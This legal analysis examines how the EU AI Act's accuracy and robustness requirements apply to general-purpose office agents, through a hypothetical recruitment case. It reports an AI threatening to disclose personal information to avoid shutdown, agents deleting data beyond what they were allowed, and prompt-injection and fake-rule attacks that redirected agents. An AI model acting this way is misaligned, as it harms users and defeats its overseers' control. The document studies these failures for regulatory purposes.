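# What accuracy and robustness legally mean for open-ended general-purpose AI agents

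## Accuracy, robustness and agents without a fixed task

Engineers measure accuracy and robustness in AI systems, and several bodies of law now require them. Roughly, an accurate system gets things right, and a robust one keeps doing so when its inputs, surroundings or components are faulty, unusual or hostile. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI, requires both of systems it classes as high-risk. Data protection law requires organisations to keep the personal data they hold accurate. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause, and advertising law forbids false claims about how well a product works.

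Most of these rules suit products with a task defined in advance, such as a scanner that looks for tumours or a program that scores loan applications. An open-ended general-purpose agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to pursue whatever goal its user sets, so it has no predefined task. Regulators and courts have barely begun to work out when such an agent is accurate or robust enough.

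### One firm, one agent, 400 applicants

In a hypothetical case, a firm buys an agent that its maker advertises for "any office task". A manager gives the agent access to the firm's files and a web browser, and asks it to rank 400 job applicants and draw up a shortlist. The agent ranks unsuitable people above suitable ones. Its summary of one applicant includes a criminal conviction that the applicant does not have. It deletes a folder that nobody asked it to touch. It also opens a web page and obeys an instruction to AI systems that a stranger has hidden there.

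Under the AI Act, the maker is the provider, the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The firm is the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority.

All of this is plausible. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for this sort of recruitment, in which a general-purpose model reads the CVs, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and a human recruiter makes the final choice. Models often present false statements as fact, an error known as hallucination. As for the folder, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions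 forbidding it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a precedent for the hidden instruction, an attack in which text concealed in a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out.

### What a score of 94% leaves out

Of the four failures, the bad ranking is the easiest to measure. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants are suitable, and the agent shortlists 40 people, 28 of whom are suitable. It has wrongly included 12 people, wrongly left out another 12, and judged the remaining 376 correctly.

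Statistical accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a test set, a collection of cases whose right answers the testers already know. Here it is 376 out of 400, or 94%. Precision and recall exclude the unsuitable applicants whom the agent correctly rejected. Precision is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable (28 of 40, or 70%). Recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the agent shortlisted (also 28 of 40). The two are equal here because the number of shortlisted applicants equals the number of suitable ones.

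Of two other agents, one shortlists nobody and the other shortlists 80 people, including 38 of the 40 suitable ones.

| Shortlist | Suitable people on it | Statistical accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 names | 28 | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| No names | 0 | 90% | undefined | 0% |
| 80 names | 38 | 89% | 47.5% | 95% |

The agent that does nothing scores 90%, because 360 of the 400 applicants are unsuitable. It scores higher than the agent that finds nearly everyone worth interviewing. The same thing happens wherever the cases being looked for are rare. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. A program that always answered "no cancer" could come close to that figure in the general population.

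Precision and recall don't settle which shortlist is best, because that depends on whom each kind of mistake harms. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a CV filter as an example in its guidance *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), which it is now reviewing after a change in UK law. If the filter lets an unqualified person through, the employer and the applicant waste some time on an interview. If it rejects a qualified person, that person loses a chance at a job and the employer loses a good candidate. An employer short of interviewers might still prefer the list of 40 names, while most of the applicants would prefer the list of 80. The arithmetic above supports the conclusion of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues that choosing a measure is partly a value judgement, however technical it looks.

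A second difficulty is deciding who is suitable. We assumed in the example that 40 people were, but in practice somebody has to make that judgement. A tumour detector can be checked against what later happened to the patients, but suitability for a job is largely a matter of opinion. The ICO warns that a system may look highly accurate when it only reproduces the average view of the people who labelled the test data.

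The invented conviction shows another limit of averages. If the agent writes 400 summaries and 399 contain no error, its score is 99.75%. That score doesn't help the applicant with the false criminal record, and some of the law that protects this applicant applies to the individual record rather than the average.

### Robustness and consistency

A robustness score is meaningful only if it is clear which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which disturbances. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The disturbances may arise by themselves, as when applicants send badly scanned CVs, or an attacker may design them, as with the hidden instruction.

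Rabanser and colleagues turn the idea into a ratio for non-malicious disturbances. They run an agent on a set of tasks under ordinary conditions, run it again with something changed, and divide the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. One change is to reword the request, since an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" should also manage "end my plan".

In the shortlist example, the manager rephrases the request without changing its meaning, and the agent again returns 40 names, but only 21 are now suitable. Precision drops from 70% to 52.5%, a ratio of 0.75, which looks poor. Statistical accuracy drops only from 94% to 90.5%, a ratio of 0.96, which looks fine. A provider could honestly report the same result as robust by choosing the more flattering measure, so the "of what" question needs an answer before the test.

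Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when nothing has changed. Suppose two agents each find 28 of the 40 suitable applicants on every run. One always finds the same 28, while the other finds a different 28 each time, roughly at random, so every suitable applicant has a 70% chance of being found. The agents have identical accuracy, precision and recall. The difference is large for the applicants, because with the second agent, whether a suitable applicant is found depends on which run the manager keeps.

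The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues propose separates the two. For each task, they take the success rate *p* over many runs and compute (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. If each suitable applicant counts as one task, the first agent scores 1, even though it rejects the same 12 good candidates every time, and the second scores 0.16. A consistent agent can therefore still be wrong. The AI Act requires consistent performance without defining it, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that testers usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness, so any flaws in those measures also affect the measurement of consistency.

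### Why an open-ended agent has no answer key

All of these calculations need a list of tasks and a way to tell success from failure. It is just about possible to specify both for shortlisting, but not for "any office task".

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not offer one, but combines four properties from earlier work. An agent operates with little supervision, breaks a high-level goal into steps, changes things in the world through software tools rather than only conversing as a chatbot does, and copes with vague instructions and new tasks. The index identifies 30 widely used products that have all four properties and can do general-purpose work, including ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The law has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's existing definitions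 of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them.

Generality causes testers the most trouble. If users may ask for anything, any test set is a sample that somebody chose, and the overall accuracy figure depends on that choice. If the agent gets 94% of shortlisting decisions and 60% of contract reviews right, its "accuracy at office work" could be anywhere between 60% and 94%, depending on the share of contract reviews in the test. Testers also cannot assume that good results on some tasks will carry over to others. Researchers call the performance of current models "jagged", meaning that it is excellent at one task and poor at a similar one.

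Even on a single task, an agent's performance can change when it moves to a new place. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Months later, a version with improved models and a second AI agent as "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

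Many tasks also have no single right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy. Two competent officials could make different allocations that are both defensible. Many office tasks are similar, such as writing a good summary, a tactful email or a sensible agenda.

One way to test agents without an answer key is to have experts judge their work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, with 1,320 tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts compare outputs and say which they prefer and why. This improves on multiple-choice tests and is probably the closest thing to a test of "any office task". But it measures how often experts prefer an output, which can differ from how often the output is correct. An expert could reasonably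 prefer a well-written report with one false sentence to a dull report with none, but the legal assessment may differ if the false sentence is about a criminal conviction.

Expert grading of finished work also misses what the agent did along the way. An agent could produce a flawless shortlist and still have deleted the folder. Testers can list a fair number of wrong actions, such as deleting files without permission, and check for them whatever the task, even though nobody can list every right action for an open-ended agent. Rabanser and colleagues do this with a list of constraints, and they keep the result out of their overall reliability score so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare disaster.

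### Four kinds of law and their enforcers

The agent's mistakes fall under four kinds of legal rule. These rules overlap, and the invented conviction could raise questions under all four, but they apply at different times and make different people responsible.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Most providers may do this assessment themselves, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, check compliance afterwards and can impose fines. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 widened its enforcement role. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment do not apply until 2 December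 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, so no authority or court has enforced them against an agent. Much of what anyone can say on the subject is therefore reasoned prediction.

Data protection duties already apply, and they last as long as an organisation handles personal data. They fall mainly on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. For the applicants' files, the controller is the firm. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires personal data to be accurate, which means that the information recorded about a person must be true. The ICO distinguishes this from statistical accuracy and says that a system need not be right 100% of the time to comply. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, often after a complaint from the person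 concerned, and the ICO enforces the British version.

Liability rules apply once somebody has suffered harm. The injured person can sue without a regulator being involved, and a court decides whether the product was defective or the defendant careless, and how much compensation is due. The court usually examines one event and its cause, so a provider with excellent average scores can still lose.

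The last kind of rule covers what sellers say about their products, such as that an agent can do "any office task" or is "94% accurate". The accuracy figure may be true and still mislead a buyer who doesn't know that an empty shortlist scores 90%. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general act against deceptive claims. In the EU, national consumer authorities and courts do most of this work, and in some countries competitors can also sue. A buyer that relied on the claim may also have a case under contract law.

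## When the EU AI Act treats a general-purpose agent as high-risk

Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy and robustness only of high-risk systems. If the firm's agent is not high-risk, its maker has no such duty under the Act, however bad the shortlist is. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for, not on its error rate.

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second covers a closed list of uses in Annex III, in eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. If an office agent is high-risk at all, it will normally be under Annex III. The recruitment entry, for example, covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job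 applications, and to evaluate candidates".

The word "intended" matters most here. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as the provider specifies it in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose which may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If a manager uses a program sold for ranking job applicants to choose which employees to dismiss, that is probably foreseeable misuse. Intended use is much harder to distinguish from misuse when an agent is meant for "any office task", because almost everything that happens in an office falls within the stated purpose.

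### The Commission's draft test

Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) deal with this problem. Paragraph 10 repeats the definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from foreseeable misuse. It adds that the intended purpose also matters later, when somebody assesses whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The same brochure can therefore help decide both whether an agent must be accurate and what it must be accurate at.

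Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the system's functions and envisaged use clearly enough to leave no ambiguity about its scope. A provider that intends the system for many contexts should describe those contexts.

Paragraph 12 applies when a provider's materials present the system as suitable for "a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently restricting what customers may use it for or ruling out high-risk uses. The European Commission would then treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. This holds "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

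The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, although Article 3(12) does not name them. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote those uses. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

Under paragraph 13, the provider classifies its own system, and market surveillance authorities supervise the result. In the part of the draft on Annex III, the European Commission explains that the provider must do this before the system goes on sale, even if nobody has yet used it for a high-risk purpose. The maker of the office agent should therefore have classified the agent before the firm considered using it to rank anyone. Paragraph 14 covers other companies that become providers through what they do with a system.

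### Human review and chains of tasks

According to the European Commission, a recruitment system can be high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. One of its examples is a tool that scores applicants and names the "top 5 candidates" while recruiters remain free to override it. The tool is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

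Human involvement can matter a little under Article 6(3), which lets providers exempt some Annex III systems. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past human decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission considers that ranking applicants fits none of these categories, because it involves a judgement about each person. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work, which is close to what the firm asked for.

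Agents complicate this because much of their work is clerical. To produce a shortlist, an agent might copy CVs into a searchable database, check professional qualifications against an official register, rank the applicants and book interviews. The European Commission would exempt separate systems that did only the database work, the register checks or the bookings. But it assesses components that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting up a product. It treats "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" the same way if their actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The clerical parts then lose their exemption unless they are genuinely separable and their output does not materially influence the decision.

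So a system is high-risk only if its linked actions serve a purpose that the provider intended, not simply because it is an agent. The provider's materials show what that purpose is.

### Three ways of selling the same agent

Suppose first that the maker advertises the agent for "any office task", and that its instructions, contract and terms never mention recruitment. Paragraph 12 fits this case almost exactly. The maker presents the agent broadly and does not exclude recruitment, and ranking CVs is a feasible and foreseeable office task. The agent is therefore high-risk, and its maker must meet the accuracy duty. Other office tasks may also make it high-risk, since Annex III covers checking individual customers' credit and evaluating staff.

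Suppose the maker keeps the slogan but adds a line to its terms of service forbidding all uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk, while its website still has a video of the agent sorting CVs. Under the draft, a bare exclusion like this is insufficient, so the agent remains high-risk. The case is closer if the maker takes the video down, because the maker could argue that a slogan promotes no use in particular. But "any office task" still includes hiring, which is inconsistent with the terms of service. On the draft's wording, the agent would probably still be high-risk.

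In a third version, the maker advertises the agent for "any office task except hiring, staff appraisal and credit checks". The instructions, contract, usage policy and technical documentation all repeat this exclusion and specifically exclude the other uses in Annex III. This agent is not high-risk. When the firm uses it to rank applicants, the firm is acting outside the agent's intended purpose, and the maker owes no duty under Article 15.

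The software may be identical in all three cases. Paragraph 12 does not require the maker to block the uses it excludes, so the third agent might rank 400 applicants on request, just like the first.

### Stated purpose or actual use

There is a decent argument for following the provider's stated purpose, though that result will look wrong to anyone who thinks the law should follow what people do with a system. Article 3(12) refers to the use intended "by the provider", and the European Commission writes elsewhere in the draft that a system whose intended purpose includes no Annex III use cannot be high-risk under that annex. Providers also have to classify a system before they sell it, when there is no actual use to examine.

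The opposing argument is that a provider could sell an agent to recruiters and profit from their use of it while disclaiming that use in the small print. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, the blogger abeldantas objects to treating general-purpose AI as a separate category when today's models will perform high-risk tasks for anyone who asks. Authorities can, however, evaluate a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to get around the rules.

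The draft takes a middle position. The provider's intention still governs, but authorities infer it from everything the provider publishes, and what customers actually do is at most evidence of what was foreseeable. The compromise has a weak point in its use of "reasonably foreseeable", the Act's phrase for a kind of misuse. Paragraph 10 places that misuse outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 uses the same phrase to help bring uses inside it. A provider could argue in court that the European Commission has widened the intended purpose beyond what the legislators set. The best answer is probably that foreseeability matters only after the provider has presented its system as general and failed to exclude high-risk uses. The Commission acknowledges that guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

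Industry groups object that paragraph 12 covers too many systems. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups told the Commission the draft leaves legal uncertainties and could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. LexisNexis describes a related worry among providers including Microsoft and OpenAI that merely allowing customers to use their systems in high-risk settings might make those systems high-risk by default. The strongest version of the objection is that a general model can do almost anything, so a rule based on capability would cover nearly all such models and leave the general-purpose category empty.

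abeldantas calls this a straw man, and on the text that seems right. Capability enters paragraph 12 only alongside broad marketing and missing exclusions. In a footnote on software that evaluates bids for contracts, the European Commission adds that such software does not become high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate a self-employed bidder. (The Act also regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them, so a system can be high-risk without emptying the category of models.)

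The objection is stronger when applied to ordinary marketing. Providers of general assistants sell them on their breadth, and under paragraph 12 each provider would have to either accept high-risk status or put exclusions in all its marketing material. The law firm Slaughter and May already suggests in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* that providers of broadly applicable systems revisit their sales materials and terms of use. If they all do, the result could be many carefully worded exclusions without much additional testing.

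### When the firm becomes the provider

Under the third version of the marketing, the agent is not high-risk when the firm buys it, yet the firm still ranks 400 people with it. Article 25(1) deals with this by turning some deployers into providers. As the European Commission summarises it, a company takes on a provider's obligations if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
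- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these could apply to the firm. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, likewise notes that a user whose use of a system qualifies as high-risk may take on the provider's obligations.

It isn't clear how much the firm has to do before this happens. If it sets the agent up as a permanent recruitment tool, with scoring rules and a link to the applicants' files, it has fairly clearly given the agent a new purpose. If a manager just asks the agent once to rank some CVs, the firm could argue that it misused the agent once and changed nothing. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

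Under the first two versions, the agent is already high-risk, so the maker remains the provider and the firm is a deployer, unless the firm rebrands or substantially modifies the agent. Careful marketing can therefore shift the accuracy duty from the company that built the agent to a customer that probably knows much less about how it works.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, partly helps that customer. Once a new provider takes over, the first one stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely and supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider needs to comply. The amended Article 25(2) now specifies that this includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosure of the system's known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical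 access, including for testing and validation. A first provider that fails to provide this help can face a fine.

With this, the firm in the example could learn whether the maker already knew that the agent invents convictions, and could test the rankings properly before relying on them.

But under an exception in Article 25(2), the first provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Exclusions that are clear and consistent enough to satisfy paragraph 12 will almost certainly satisfy this exception too. So when the firm is most likely to become the provider, it may have to show that the agent is accurate without any right under Article 25(2) to the first provider's documents. The firm could try to secure them by contract before it buys the agent, or it could decide not to rank applicants with an agent whose first provider has told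 it not to. The legislators presumably had the second option in mind.

When the provider changes, the supervisor can change too. Under the European Union's amendment, the AI Office alone supervises the provider of a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both the model and the system. There are exceptions, but recruitment is not among them. An agent's maker that trained its own model would therefore answer to the AI Office, while a firm that became the provider by repurposing the agent would normally answer to a national authority.

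### Dates and the missing final guidelines

The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

As a further concession, the rules apply to a high-risk system that a provider put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, a single unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. An agent that went on sale in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from the accuracy duty after December 2027 if its maker left the design unchanged. Few makers will want to do that, since they often replace the model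 inside an agent, so the exemption will largely depend on whether authorities regard a new model as a significant change.

According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation on the guidelines to 23 July 2026 and undertook to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published one by early December, so paragraph 12 may still be dropped. Dropping it might change less than the dispute suggests. Article 3(12) already counts sales materials, and "any office task" includes hiring on any ordinary reading, so the first version of the agent would probably be high-risk anyway. The paragraph matters most for the second version, where the terms of service exclude some of what the advertisement promises, because Article 3(12) does not settle which prevails.

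## What Article 15 of the AI Act asks of such an agent

Suppose the maker advertised the agent for "any office task" and excluded nothing, which makes the agent high-risk. From December 2027, the maker must then comply with *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, which sets no numerical threshold. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Under paragraph 3, the maker must declare the agent's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers attacks.

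### Accuracy at a designed task

The Act does not define accuracy. The best indication of its meaning is in the Commission's request for a European standard, where, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report, accuracy means a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed" and is distinguished from statistical accuracy. The maker therefore has to show that the agent performs its intended task, and reporting that it gets 94% of shortlisting decisions right is not enough by itself.

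This meaning suits a law that covers products as different as medical scanners and loan software, but it is hard to define precisely. Schnurr (2025) points out in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* that task performance has many dimensions, and that accuracy in this sense could even include how long the system takes.

Under *Recital 74* of the EU AI Act, the appropriate level of accuracy and robustness depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". (Recitals are explanatory passages before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves.) A tumour scanner has one task, and its maker can compare it with other scanners and with radiologists. An agent for "any office task" is designed for every kind of office work, and each kind has its own state of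 the art.

The lifecycle requirement matters because makers keep changing agents after selling them. If the maker tests the agent in January and replaces the underlying model in March, the declared figure describes a product that customers no longer use. If the model belongs to another company, that company may change it without the maker doing anything. Punzi and colleagues ask providers of recruitment tools whether they have tested for failures in the third-party systems they depend on, such as outages and changes in a model's behaviour. They suggest version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for odd outputs as evidence.

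### Choosing a metric and a threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the provider's work into choosing which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what score is good enough. Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to document the metrics, why they are appropriate for the system, and the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. Neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe a metric or the form of the justification.

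How the provider balances its metrics can decide the result. A common way to combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) is the F-score:

*F* = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

A higher β gives recall more weight. The list of 40 names has precision and recall of 70%, and the list of 80 names has precision of 47.5% and recall of 95%. If β is 1, the shorter list scores 0.70 and the longer one 0.63, but if β is 2, the longer list scores 0.79 and the shorter one stays at 0.70. A customer who sees only the final score can't tell which kind of mistake the maker cared about, so it is better to report precision and recall separately.

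Measurement adds uncertainty, especially when the test is small. If a test includes 40 suitable applicants and the agent finds 28, its recall in that test is 70%, but a 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 82%. With 400 suitable applicants and the same recall, the interval narrows to about 65% to 74%.

The hardest choice is where to set the accuracy threshold. Schnurr proposes that a system should be at least as accurate as people are on average at the same task, or as an ordinary technical system if one is in common use and does better. Other AI systems would raise this minimum only once their performance was well established and no longer exceptional. A provider would be allowed to fall below the minimum if it proved that the system's benefits to society outweighed the risks of its lower accuracy. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a project that Amazon and Microsoft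 supported, though CERRE states that its supporters are not responsible for the contents.

The proposal is at least usable. If recruiters on average find 65% of suitable applicants, an agent that finds 70% passes, although the test with 40 suitable applicants is too small to establish that difference. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the right comparison might be the best human rather than the average one, and that a tool that only sorts cases for a human expert might need less accuracy than one that replaces the expert.

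When accuracy on a task can't be measured with accepted metrics, Schnurr suggests asking whether the system is accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its intended users. Many of an open-ended agent's tasks would fall under this fallback, but in recruitment it would protect the recruiter, who is the user, rather than the applicants, who are the people at risk.

### Faults and attacks

Paragraph 4 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. For example, an agent might learn which applicants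 to recommend from the firm's past interviews. If it wrongly left out older applicants at first, few of them would appear in those interviews, and it could become even less likely to recommend them.

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Engineers often use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) instead assigns unintentional causes to robustness under paragraph 4 and deliberate ones to cybersecurity under paragraph 5. It places jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, under cybersecurity.

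They do not discuss instructions hidden in web pages, but the instruction the office agent obeyed fits paragraph 5 well. A stranger planted it on purpose, had no authority over the agent, and exploited the agent's failure to separate text it should read from commands it should follow. Paragraph 5 mentions inputs designed to make a model err, and its list of attacks is not exhaustive. If the page had instead contained a harmless note for the page owner's chatbot, and the office agent had followed it by accident, the failure would fall under paragraph 4.

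Nolte and colleagues also note that the wording is "resilient" in paragraph 5 but "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. It would be odd to read the unqualified "resilient" as a demand for perfect security, because no provider could meet that demand and the next sentence of paragraph 5 requires solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

### When a task has no agreed standard

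Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15 relies on proxies for good performance instead of requiring an agent to behave as people expect. Accuracy requires a standard for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and tasks such as allocating scarce housing assistance have no such standard. Consistency has the same problem because testers usually derive it from measures of accuracy.

The Act's broad notion of accuracy partly resolves this problem. If accuracy means doing the task the agent was designed for, the maker could measure how often experienced office workers accept the agent's agendas or emails, even though there is no single correct agenda. That works where experts mostly agree, but badly for the housing case.

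Gardhouse and colleagues are only half right that robustness needs no fixed standard. They think it fits agents better than accuracy does because it concerns whether behaviour stays stable as conditions change, and so can be tested without one. A tester can check without an answer key whether an agent gives the same shortlist after a manager rewords the request, but an agent that reliably produces the same bad shortlist would pass. To find out whether the agent still performs well after the change, the tester needs to know what good performance is.

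Their main objection is that the Act treats robustness too narrowly, as resistance to technical faults. Examples are backups that take over when a component fails, safeguards that block low-confidence outputs, and shutdown mechanisms that respond to predefined error conditions. For systems that change after sale, the Act deals almost exclusively with biased feedback. This largely leaves out agents whose objectives change, agents that pursue a goal by unintended means, and harms that build up over long interactions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to emails at a simulated company. Although no component had failed, Claude threatened to disclose personal information after finding that managers planned to shut it down, unless they cancelled the plan.

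Article 15 can also be read more widely. Paragraph 4 covers errors that arise from dealing with people, and it provides that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, without requiring it. Recital 75 refers to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" and to "unexpected situations", and suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system operating outside set boundaries. Blackmail is undesirable behaviour, but the recital concerns behaviour that results from "limitations" in the system or its surroundings, and a provider could argue that blackmail results from an agent's capability rather than a limitation. No court has ruled on the point, but the wider reading seems better, because a mechanism that stops an agent at a boundary is useful whatever made the agent cross it.

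### The vending machine trials

Anthropic's 2025 experiments with a small shop can be used to test the wording of Article 15 on real failures. The article would not apply to them, since running a vending machine is not a high-risk use, but they are useful because the task was unusually clear. Most office tasks have no measure of success as simple as profit. In the first trial, described in *Project Vend*, the agent was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products and was told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

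The first trial used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The second, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) calls phase two, used Sonnet 4 and 4.5 with better tools. These models are now old, and newer ones may well avoid many of the same mistakes. The legal question is which paragraph of Article 15 each mistake would breach if the agent were a high-risk system.

| What the agent did | Closest part of Article 15 | Difficulty |
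| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15 online | Accuracy (paragraph 1) | One bad decision may leave overall accuracy at an appropriate level |
| Told customers to pay into an account that it had invented | Accuracy (paragraph 1) or an internal error (paragraph 4) | Profit alone may not reveal the mistake |
| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Consistency (paragraph 1) | The Act does not define consistency |
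| Claimed that it would deliver products in person, in a blue blazer | An internal error (paragraph 4) | Nobody knows what triggered it |
| Prepared to sign an illegal contract for onions | Possibly none | It was pursuing profit, as instructed |
| Cut all prices to zero after a reporter cited a fake rule | Attack (paragraph 5) | The reporter had permission to talk to the agent |

The onion contract is the clearest example of the gap. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the shop agent and its AI "CEO" were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Nothing failed technically, and nothing suggests that the engineer meant to attack the system. The plan might breach the accuracy requirement if the agent was designed to make a profit lawfully, but its instructions mentioned only profit.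 Whether the agent performed accurately thus depends on how its maker described the task.

FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the fake rule. The newspaper's director of data journalism told the agent that it was breaking a company rule and must stop charging for goods, and the agent complied. The test that Nolte and colleagues use would place this under cybersecurity because it was deliberate. But Anthropic had handed the shop to the newsroom for testing, so the director was hardly an intruder. The most sensible reading is probably that a person can be authorised to do some things and not others, so customers may buy from the shop but may not set its prices.

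An employee who misremembered a company rule could send the same message with the same result, and paragraph 4 would then apply. A provider usually can't distinguish the two cases by reading the message, so it needs to test for both.

The trials also show a weakness in redundancy, the Act's main example of a robustness measure. The second trial added the AI "CEO" partly to stop the shop agent giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the "CEO" approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the "CEO" shared many of the shop agent's blind spots because both ran on the same model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that staff in the newspaper's office faked a board resolution and both agents accepted it.

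If two agents each wrongly approve one bad request in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will approve the same bad request one time in a hundred. The second agent doesn't help if it always makes the same mistakes as the first, because one bad request in ten still gets through. In the second trial, Anthropic had more success with a simpler measure, instructing the shop agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. This made its offers slower and more expensive but more realistic.

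### A list of permitted tasks

The maker of the office agent could answer much of this criticism by publishing a list of perhaps thirty tasks, declaring a metric and an accuracy level for each, and forbidding all other uses. The metrics could be precision and recall for shortlisting, the share of correct fields for invoice entry, and the approval rate from human reviewers for meeting notes. Article 15 would then apply to the agent much as it does to a scanner. Schnurr's suggestion of common metrics and test sets for each area of risk would make this easier.

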